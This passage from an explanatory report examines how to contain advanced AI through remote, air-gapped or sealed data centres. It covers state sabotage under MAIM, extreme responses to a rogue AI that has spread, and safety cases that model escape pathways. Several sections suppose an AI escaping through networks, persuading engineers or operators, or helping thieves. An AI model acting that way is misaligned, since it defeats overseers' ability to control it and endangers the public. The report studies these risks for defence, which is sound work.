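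None of this helps if a usable copy already exists elsewhere, for example in a backup or at a site that serves customers. T(copy) is then zero, and destroying the facility removes only one of the places where the model can run.

### Sabotage by rival states

A foreign government might destroy a facility without the owner's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat could keep countries from racing recklessly, and calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

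The argument is that rivals have both a strong reason and the means to stop a country from getting far ahead in AI. That country may use its lead to dominate the others, or it may lose control of its own system and endanger everyone. Rivals can sabotage a large AI project because it depends on huge buildings, power stations, cooling equipment and many employees. Each country therefore knows that trying to race ahead would probably provoke sabotage, which gives it a reason to hold back.

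Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to begin with spying. Rivals might then pay an insider to tamper with training data, or have hackers covertly spoil a training run. More openly, they could launch cyberattacks on a site's cooling or power. Missile strikes on data centres could follow, though the three think these would probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centres far from major cities, as the superpowers did with many missile silos during the Cold War, so that a strike on them would kill fewer people. This part of their argument is sound whether or not isolation helps contain the AI.

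Fewer expected deaths could also make an attack more likely. A government that would hesitate to bomb a data centre in a city might be willing to bomb one in a desert. For supporters of MAIM this is an advantage, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. But it could also make a government more likely to attack after misjudging what a data centre is doing.

One major objection is that a rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Satellites can photograph a building and its power lines, but they cannot show that researchers inside have found a much better training method. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that spies can find out a great deal, and that countries could agree to inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Inspections would help, but without an agreement to allow them, a rival would have to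 rely on spies, who may learn of a breakthrough too late.

Critics also doubt that data centres will stay vulnerable, because a country could bury them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that building underground would take three to five times as long and be far more expensive, and that cooling an enormous computer there would be difficult. Hackers and insiders could still sabotage a buried data centre. The reply is convincing for a country in a hurry, since several years is a long delay in AI, but weaker for one that expects an attack anyway.

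The most serious danger is that an attack on a data centre starts a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing an existing situation, because rivals can already sabotage AI projects. They want governments to discuss possible responses beforehand and to develop cyberattacks, so that nobody has to start with missiles. But a cyberattack on a power station can also kill people, and the country under attack may not know whether more attacks will follow. Nuclear deterrence had a fairly clear trigger in the launch of a missile, whereas AI progress is gradual and governments may disagree about which step justifies an attack.

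Even a successful attack may only delay a project, because the owner can resume work on other chips if the weights survive elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine deterrence with measures to track advanced chips and protect weights from theft.

### The attacks in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the exchange damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 September that some of the Amazon centres' services were still disrupted.

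A month after the attacks, Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Stargate is a much larger project, an AI campus planned for ten square miles of desert outside Abu Dhabi. A map in the video showed the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

The UAE has since begun replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites across the country, according to a Reuters report that Stan summarises. Planners have discussed putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. They have also considered blast-resistant concrete and air defences that could shoot down drones and missiles or jam their electronics. Reuters based its report on six unnamed sources, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan, or how the changes would affect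 cost and schedule.

The desert location would have kept many people out of danger, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, but it did not stop Iran from threatening the site. The campus was large, easy to find and next to a military base. The owner of a remote site still needs another way to prevent an attack.

The case provides little evidence about whether MAIM would deter a dangerous AI project. Nothing in Stan's account suggests that Iran attacked because it feared a particular model, and Iran was already in conflict with countries that hosted American forces. The UAE's reported reaction does matter for the theory, though, because Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that vulnerable countries will hold back, and the UAE apparently made its data centres harder to hit instead.

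### Hardening against enemies

The planned protections would also make the sites harder to destroy in an emergency. Computers inside a mountain are harder for any air force to bomb, including a friendly one. Spreading the computers across many buildings gives an attacker more targets to hit, but the owner also has to stop all of the buildings before a model can move between them. If an emergency stop works 95 per cent of the time at each site, and failures are independent, eight sites will all stop only about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸). Backup generators keep a site running if an enemy attacks the power lines, but also if a government tries to shut the site down by cutting them.

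Strategists disagree in the same way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient so that the country can avoid disaster however AI develops. MAIM works only if important AI projects remain vulnerable to rivals, so a country that thoroughly follows the rideout strategy weakens MAIM.

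An owner can avoid part of the conflict by protecting the site against outside attack and installing inside it the means to shut it down or destroy it, such as breakers, cable cutters and a system for erasing keys. This works as long as the people inside are willing to use them. If managers refuse, or a model has persuaded them that nothing is wrong, a government trying to get in faces the same thick walls and guards as an enemy would.

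An enemy could also turn the internal controls against the owner. A spy who recruited three of Guillotine's seven administrators could destroy the facility without firing a missile. Owners who fear sabotage will want more approvals and longer delays before anyone can use the harshest controls, and each delay adds to T(decide). It therefore seems best to keep cables quick and easy to disconnect, even at a heavily defended site, because an enemy who disconnects them would interrupt operations without causing permanent damage.

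Several independent sites are a poor choice for a model so dangerous that its owner may need to destroy every copy at short notice, though they make sense for a commercial service that has to survive a war.

### When a copy is already loose

Destroying a rogue AI's original facility will not stop it if it has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses that the United States could in theory attempt quickly and on its own.

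One way to disable large computing centres is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same wire. Large computing centres may have this kind of protection because of how they are built, so the pulse might damage homes and power lines more than the computers it was meant to disable.

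Another problem is the number of weapons needed. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

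The attack would also damage the power grids and communications that people need to survive and fight the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, it might recover sooner than its opponents. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might fire back. Vermeer concludes that such an attack could make sense only against a threat to the survival of humanity or the US government, and only if several doubtful assumptions about its effects were correct.

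A global internet shutdown is less violent but also very difficult. Governments could try to corrupt the instructions that direct traffic between networks, disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. This might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, so some connections would probably survive. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose systems they depend on, and the people organising the response could lose contact with one another.

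The last option is to release specialised AI programs that would find and disrupt the rogue AI. They could be more selective than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated AI, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer thinks none of the three is likely to be reliable and recommends that governments plan together before a crisis and prioritise prevention. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because his study concerned an AI that had already spread or was about to. Those measures are far less destructive, but they have to work while the model is still in a known place.

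## Keeping a site isolated under commercial pressure

A model stays in a known place only while its owner keeps it there, and owners usually make money by connecting models to customers. The commercial pressure to end isolation depends on the kind of isolation. A remote site with enough electricity costs little more than an ordinary one, and its owner can still sell to customers worldwide. An owner who keeps a site disconnected gives up most of the income it could earn.

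### What distance costs

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. For a customer 3,000 kilometres from a data centre, the signal's journey there and back takes

2 × 3,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.03 seconds

or 30 milliseconds. The model itself needs far longer to write its answer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the speed of leading models at about 100 words per second, so an answer of 1,000 words takes around ten seconds. Distance adds 0.3 per cent to that. Even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

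Some uses need faster replies, such as self-driving cars and video games that AI generates as people play. Delays also add up for an agent that must wait for each reply before sending its next request. A thousand exchanges over 3,000 kilometres add 30 seconds. Brookings gives delay more weight than Epoch AI does and argues that running models near their users can improve performance and reduce the cost of carrying data. It agrees that training depends much less on location.

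Remoteness also has little effect on the largest expense, computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for this hardware. If a remote location made everything else 20 per cent more expensive, the total would rise by about 6 per cent.

Time matters more than building costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre that would be worth about $10 billion over its life. It calculated how much of that value the owner would lose in several situations.

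| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The owner loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| The site opens three months late | $178 million |
| The government puts moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its trends more than any single figure. The trend is clear enough to explain what companies do. Building far from people costs little extra if power is available nearby, and an empty plot beside a gas pipeline can be worth more than a suburban one with a three-year wait for a grid connection. But a remote plot that needs a new power line could be ruinous, because a new American transmission line takes ten years to build on average, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*.

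### What disconnection costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the same 100-megawatt data centre would take in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. A disconnected site would forgo that revenue because it cannot rent out its chips or answer customers' questions online. Within three months, the lost revenue would exceed the value a connected site would lose by opening a year late. The comparison is rough, since the revenue figure ignores running costs and a laboratory also benefits from using its model for research. Even so, disconnection is clearly the more expensive kind of isolation.

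The owner of a disconnected site can earn money from a model only if its outputs or its weights leave.

Selling outputs works only if they are valuable and fairly short. Suppose ten people check everything that leaves the site, and each reads 96,000 words a day. They can release about 29 million words a month, so the owner would have to charge about $7 a word to earn $200 million a month. An ordinary chatbot answer isn't worth that much, though the design of a successful drug could be.

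A developer makes far more profit by copying a finished model to connected data centres and selling access from there than by keeping it isolated. The original site stays offline and starts training the next model. This arrangement is reasonable if the released model has passed good tests, but isolation then contains only the models that the developer has not yet released.

### Where the data centres are going

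In late November 2026, Epoch AI had data on 99 large AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Their computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the total was 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest were all in or near towns.

| Site | Power for computers (megawatts) | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people |
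| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | A small Indiana town west of South Bend |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | Abilene, a Texas city of about 130,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | A suburb of Columbus, Ohio |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | A town on the southern edge of the Atlanta area |

Epoch AI gets much of its data on large AI data centers from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and from building permits. About 80 per cent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is in Mount Pleasant, between Milwaukee and Chicago, and should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The list is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites covered in September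 accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Epoch AI's guide attributes this pattern mainly to electricity. Companies choose states with plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles because they can get a gigawatt of power to one place sooner. Many build their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, as OpenAI planned to do at Abilene. Speed also affects which countries companies choose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project typically takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, not counting early planning and land permits.

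Towns and states also compete with subsidies. The city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and improvements for a single data centre project, and an agreement for payments in place of taxes. Residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, due on 1 December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

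Such campaigns have become common. By 13 November, American voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres during the year, and 46 of them limited development. That proportion probably overstates the hostility, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, but other evidence also shows widespread opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. In an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area.

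Opposition gives developers a commercial reason to build in less populated areas, though moving there resolves only some of the complaints. Fans at a site 50 kilometres from the nearest town won't keep residents awake, but the site may still draw on the same grid and aquifer. One resident quoted by Fortune objected that electricity customers, not developers, pay for new infrastructure. Brookings reports that some governors are considering taxes on data centres' energy use, which would apply anywhere in the state.

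### Army bases and foreign sites

In November 2026 the US Army offered companies land for power stations and data centres at nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Sierra Army Depot in California. According to Cook (2026), *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, leases last 25 years and can be extended, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027. If the grid fails, a site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. The Army also wants developers to avoid taking water from aquifers.

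The Army says it prefers projects that combine a power station with a data centre, according to Wilkins (2026) in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. It will consider a power station on its own, but will not consider a data centre without one. The 14-day requirement would also keep a model running if officials cut the grid supply.

The Army's earlier offers of base land suggest a financial motive rather than a containment plan, even though bases have fences, guards and often a great deal of empty land. DefenseScoop found documents in which the Army said it wanted to "maximize" its financial return on unused land. One parcel at Fort Hood was within half a mile of homes and businesses, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. In *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the Army announced that it had chosen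 companies to negotiate for sites at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Dugway is a remote desert testing ground, but the data centre there would be commercial and would normally need an internet connection. The Air Force has a similar programme, and its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* states that the centres will mainly serve commercial customers.

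Putting AI inside a military base could make it harder to control through international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to send inspectors to count the other's chips and check how they were connected. A government is much less likely to admit foreign inspectors if they have to pass its weapons stores, and it could use military secrecy as an excuse to delay a visit. The recommendation seems sound for any country that may want such an agreement, but a government can follow it cheaply only before it builds the data centre.

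Other developers are looking abroad. In August 2026 Brookings described pressures that might push them there, including slow grid connections, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and local opposition. Countries in the Persian Gulf offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment from state funds. But a developer that builds there becomes subject to another government, which may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site operates. Once the developer has spent billions on buildings, the host country also gains influence over it and its home government.

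Brookings therefore wants the United States to decide which kinds of AI work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. The security risks it links to location are theft, sabotage, dependence on a host country and physical attack. It does not discuss an AI that escapes its developers' control. The UAE's reported plan to split up its large desert campus was likewise a response to Iranian attacks and threats.

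Containment therefore explains none of these choices. Companies want electricity soon, the Army wants income and reliable power, and governments want AI industries that enemies cannot easily steal from or bomb. Some of the sites will be remote, but their owners have no reason to keep them disconnected.

### How isolation wears away

Even a developer that starts with a closed site will face requests to open it. The biggest concession is copying the weights to other sites and selling access. Suppose the original site is perfectly secure, but the model also runs at 30 other data centres, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing a copy. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy within a year is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). With five other sites, it is about 5 per cent. Distance adds little delay for most users, so a developer could serve much of the world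 from a few well-guarded sites. The main reason to use more is the difficulty of finding enough electricity at each one.

Training may also spread. In Scher and Thiergart's example of training Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, each group of 128 chips trains on different data, and the groups combine their corrections to the weights after every step.

1. The corrections fill about 812 gigabytes and a step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group must send 131 gigabytes a second. That is about 100 times what a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry.
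2. Experiments suggest that the groups can combine their corrections 100 times less often, or once every 620 seconds, without much loss of quality.
3. Other experiments have compressed the corrections about 100-fold, to 8.1 gigabytes.
4. With both methods, each group sends only about 13 megabytes a second, which a good office connection can handle.

The combined saving of 10,000-fold is a rough estimate. The experiments that combined corrections less often were run on much smaller models, and the compression experiments were run on models that had already finished most of their training.

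An outbound bandwidth limit of 1 megabit per second would make training across several campuses impractical, because sending 8.1 gigabytes would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes. A developer who wanted to train this way would have to raise the limit about 100-fold, and a terabyte of weights could then leave the site in less than a day.

Experts disagree about how soon developers will want to spread training across several sites. Epoch AI, in a guide written before the first gigawatt-scale site opened, expected most training to stay at single sites for another two years, since the largest planned data centres were big enough. One site is also simpler to run and may be cheaper to build. IFP, a think tank, expects the largest clusters of 2030 to span several data centres, possibly in different regions, because a company can then use spare electricity wherever it finds some. The power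 shortage that leads companies to build in remote areas may therefore also lead them to connect those sites to each other.

Researchers will also want to log in from a city, and specialists who repair chips or cooling systems will want to diagnose faults from their own offices. Such requests are hard to refuse in an emergency. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that after the fighting in the Gulf began, some data centre developers there changed their rules on working in person because travel and attendance had become dangerous. An isolated site would need a plan for running safely with fewer people, or its managers might open a remote connection during a crisis.

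A growing site is also hard to close to outsiders. At Abilene, the first chips arrived in June 2025, and about 3,000 workers were on site that July. Companies open large campuses in stages, so builders from many firms may work beside running computers for years. Epoch AI points out that vetting all of them is hard. A developer could fence off each finished building, but it would then have to connect new buildings to old ones without letting the builders near the weights.

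Each exception may be sensible when a manager approves it, but exceptions become dangerous when nobody later withdraws them. If staff ask for one new connection a month and managers approve one request in ten, the site will have about six extra connections after five years. Nuclear regulators similarly shortened the required distances around reactors, though often for good engineering reasons. A simple remedy is to make every exception expire after 30 days unless someone other than the requester renews it. The operator also needs a list of open connections so that none is left open because people forgot about it.

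Competition makes all these requests harder to refuse. Tim Fist of IFP argues in the proposal for Special Compute Zones that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and that a company that spent enough to stop the best state-backed hackers could fall behind. Isolation carries the same risk. If air-gapped research takes 20 per cent longer, a project that takes a rival a year takes the isolated developer more than 14 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that an early lead also grows, because better models attract more customers and help to build the next generation. A developer that isolates its work may end up with a very safe site but no influence over how others build the strongest models.

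### When the same model needs fewer chips

Isolation is easiest to enforce while a dangerous capability requires a huge building, and that period may be short. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall.

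Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to offer some capability to its customers today. If the whole saving came from needing fewer chips, it would need about 770 after one year, 59 after two and five after three. The number of chips would fall more slowly than this, because part of the saving comes from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of using models, not training them. Training has become cheaper too, as the fall in the cost of a GPT-2 equivalent shows, so a smaller group may eventually be able to build a comparable model without stealing anything.

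Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers use the extra power to build stronger models, while others learn to produce the older ones with less power. A remote site can therefore contain the newest capabilities for perhaps a year or two, but it cannot permanently keep any of them from spreading. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to fix the software that these models can attack, or to prepare for their other dangers.

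A rule that applies only to very large sites will gradually miss more of the systems it was meant to cover. Lowering the threshold every year helps, but it brings in thousands of ordinary data centres that are harder to inspect. ControlAI wants all countries to prohibit superintelligent AI, because companies that could not build data centres in one country could move to another.

### Rules that could keep a site closed

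Developers badly want permission to build sooner, and governments can offer it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast approval for projects that meet public conditions, such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. Fist's Special Compute Zones would apply this idea to security. The government would speed up permits and help finance power stations in regions with AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign states. Officials would help by vetting staff, testing defences and screening devices that enter the site.

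If the value of opening early grows in proportion to a site's size, opening a five-gigawatt site one year sooner is worth about $27 billion to its owner. A government could demand a great deal in exchange for that year, including an air gap around the training computers. Its bargaining power falls once the site is running, so it should attach the condition to something the developer will still need, such as an operating licence or a lease. The Army could have made offline training a condition of its 25-year leases, but the terms that Cook and Wilkins report concern power and water.

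Someone also has to check that a condition is being met. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would eventually inspect data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. It would examine only the largest clusters and would protect trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets matters politically because in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing them.

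Isolation may be easier to inspect than most AI safety measures. An inspector can follow a cable, test a one-way link or read the setting on a switch without seeing the model or its training data. Scher and Thiergart propose a similarly inspectable limit on the links between groups of chips. A physical switch would hold each group to about 1 megabit per second, enough for text answers but far too little for large-scale training, and cameras could show whether anyone had moved the switch.

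Finding every site is more difficult. Satellite images can show rows of chillers, but not whether the building has an internet connection, and they may miss a small facility. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country might store chips in undeclared buildings or secret rooms, or move them during an inspection. Inspectors could track purchases of data centre equipment, film the exits and check whatever leaves. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make them and many small sites could train a model together. Because small sites could work together, inspecting only the largest clusters would probably not be enough for long.

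Insurance could make isolation cheaper to maintain, since an insurer can charge less for a safer site. Insurers can react quickly to a visible danger. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. But insurers have long experience of war and no comparable record of escaped models from which to set a price. The two official estimates for the Kansas animal laboratory show how far wrong such a calculation can go.

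Legal liability has a related weakness, which is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Making a developer pay for any harm an escaped model caused would give it a strong reason to keep its sites closed, but a trillion-dollar claim may deter it no more than a claim just large enough to bankrupt it. The United States faced this problem with nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must carry insurance, and they now also share the cost of a large accident, but the law caps their total liability. A similar law for AI could require isolation as a condition of cover.

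Developers could also supervise one another. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams evaluate every nuclear plant in the country, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when it sets premiums. The utilities had good reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also mostly sold electricity in separate regions, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show a rival how they train their models. Competition authorities might also object to an agreement that limited what companies could sell.

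ControlAI suggests handling rivals in other countries through agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that none has to accept limits alone. A developer or government could similarly commit to training offline provided its main competitors did too, and inspectors could check the cables on both sides. The hard part is agreeing on who counts as a main competitor when the necessary hardware keeps getting cheaper.

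OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access in October 2026, even though security work was already slowing OpenAI's research. This is the best evidence that companies will accept some isolation. But the restrictions are only weeks old, and they still let both companies sell finished models online. OpenAI will also judge for itself when its safeguards are good enough to lift its restriction.

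## Judging a proposed site: a worked comparison

Operators in several hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A developer that wants credit for isolating its AI could write one too, and an assessor could then check each claim instead of taking the isolation on trust.

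### The isolation argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early version of the argument for AI. It makes two claims:

1. The AI can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
2. The AI cannot cause a catastrophe by acting through those channels.

The example is an air-gapped system that only a few trusted developers can use. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies the AI could carry out through its channels and turns them into harmless practice tasks. Researchers then train the AI to do these tasks as well as it can. If it still fails by a wide margin, it probably could not carry out the real attacks. The argument depends on human thieves being unable to get the weights, which the developer has to prove separately.

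Clymer and colleagues rate the argument on three scales.

| Scale | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Strong | A leading company could put it into practice within a year, without fundamental research |
| Maximum strength | Strong | It could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level without other arguments |
| Scalability | Weak or moderate | "Moderate" requires that it still work for AI able to do half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a major economy |

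They give both labels for scalability, but their reasoning supports "weak". Most cognitive work requires contact with the world, so an isolated AI could do less than half of it.

The argument also gets weaker as the AI becomes more capable, because the red team may miss a strategy that the AI would find. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that this will happen with persuasion. Once an AI is about as persuasive as human experts, a red team can hardly claim to have tried the best arguments the AI could make to its operators.

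*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes that the AI may request any action, so its result doesn't depend on which attacks a red team thinks of. It proves, with a computer checking each step, that the software between the AI and the outside world carries out only permitted actions. The proof covers PocketFlow, a small program for building AI agents. It holds only if the AI can't bypass that software, for example through a bug in the operating system, so an air gap would still be useful. The proof also doesn't show whether a permitted message is true or manipulative.

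Feakins and his co-authors, who study safety in other industries, object that AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished system. In those industries, a safety case begins with the first design choices and continues until the system is retired. A model could escape during training, so the developer should have the safety case ready before the first training run.

### Three designs

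| Design | What the developer can sell | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Remote campus with an internet connection | Online access to the model | Neither outsiders nor the model can misuse the connection |
| Air-gapped training site that later ships its weights | Copies that run on customers' hardware | Every customer protects its copy |
| Sealed site that releases only checked outputs | Short results, such as designs and proofs | The checkers can recognise a harmful output |

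The connected campus needs almost the same safety case as a suburban data centre, except that the part about physical danger to neighbours is easier to write.

The air-gapped training site protects the model while it is new and poorly understood, but once the weights are shipped, they have to be protected in the customers' buildings. Anthropic points out that running a model requires full access to its weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. So the weights are readable somewhere inside the customer's machine. Special chips can hide them from other software, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial versions are not designed to resist physical attacks, and a dishonest customer has physical access to the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result,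 since many safeguards are part of the weights.

Shipping the weights also makes misuse harder to notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest that keeping them in a few places may be the only chance to monitor everything a model does.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the closest detailed plan for a sealed site. It describes buildings for running trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. One-way links carry data in and out, the software is fixed, and few people may enter. RAND believes developers could build such centres today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response because these restrictions rule out many ordinary uses. The plan protects the model from spies, so a developer worried about what the model itself might do would have to add checks on its outputs. The developer would also need another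 protected site for training.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assessor estimates the chance that each escape pathway leads to serious harm within a year. All the numbers here are invented.

- Network connection: 10 per cent
- Insider: 5 per cent
- Theft by outsiders: 5 per cent
- Authorised release: 30 per cent
- Physical damage to neighbours: 0.1 per cent

If the pathways are independent, the chance of harm through at least one of them is

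1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.999) ≈ 43.2 per cent

The developer could then consider several changes.

| Change | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 per cent |
| A remote location cuts physical damage tenfold, to 0.01 per cent | 43.1 per cent |
| An air gap cuts the network risk to 2 per cent | 38.2 per cent |
| The developer releases nothing | 18.9 per cent |
| The developer releases nothing and adds the air gap | 11.6 per cent |

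Remoteness makes almost no difference because it reduces a risk that was already tiny. The air gap by itself lowers the chance of harm during the year by 5 percentage points, but by about 7 if the developer has also stopped releasing anything. Closing another pathway helps less while authorised releases continue, because they are likely to cause harm anyway.

The remote connected campus has a total risk of 43.1 per cent. For the site that ships its weights, suppose the air gap cuts the network risk to 2 per cent, but each customer site has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its copy. The total risk is then about 41 per cent with five customer sites. Nine sites cancel the benefit of the air gap, and with 30 the total risk is about 54 per cent.

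For the sealed site, suppose a harmful output gets past the checkers in 3 per cent of years and the network risk is again 2 per cent. The total risk is about 14 per cent, most of it from insiders and thieves. The site's owner would gain more from better staff controls than from further work on the network.

### When the ranking changes

Different inputs can make a different measure the most useful. The table shows how many percentage points each measure removes in three situations.

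| Situation | Starting total | Remote location | Air gap | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 43.2 per cent | 0.05 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| Research laboratory with a 1 per cent release risk | 19.7 per cent | 0.07 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| City site in wartime, with a 20 per cent risk to neighbours | 54.5 per cent | 10.2 | 4.0 | 19.5 |

An air gap is the best choice for the research laboratory, where the risk of a release is already low. In wartime, moving the site away from people helps more than the air gap does.

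The combined chance also counts every kind of harm equally. A customer who uses a released model for fraud does far less damage than a model that escapes and attacks hospitals. Suppose harm through authorised release counts as 1 unit, physical damage as 10, an insider leak or a theft as 20, and an escape over the network as 100. Multiplying each by its probability gives an expected harm of about 12.3 units a year, of which the network accounts for 10. The air gap removes 8 units and stopping all releases removes 0.3, so the ranking of these two measures reverses even though the probabilities are the same.

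Clymer and colleagues recommend setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do. An assessor who follows this advice would report a separate probability for each kind of harm, because a single total doesn't show how likely the worse ones are.

### Failures with a common cause

The pathways are not independent, since one capable AI could find a flaw in the network, persuade an engineer and help a thief. With the same five probabilities, the combined chance could be as low as 30 per cent, if the other failures occur only in years when a release also causes harm, or as high as 50.1 per cent, if no two failures occur in the same year.

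A common cause has a larger effect on the chance of several failures at once. The network, insider and theft pathways would all fail in the same year about once in 4,000 years if they were independent, but could do so as often as once in 20 years if one capable AI were behind all three.

Closing one pathway may also increase the pressure on another. Suppose the air gap cuts the network risk by 8 points, but the AI turns to persuading staff and the insider risk rises from 5 to 9 per cent. The total falls only to 40.8 per cent, so the air gap is worth about half as much as it first seemed. Clymer and colleagues allow for such links by combining pathways A and B as

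1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

where P(A | not B) is the chance of A in cases where B does not happen. An assessor would ask how likely an AI is to win over an insider given that it has failed to get out through the network.

Developers can also react to a failed attempt. If a developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches one attempt, the chance that an AI which keeps trying succeeds first is

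P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

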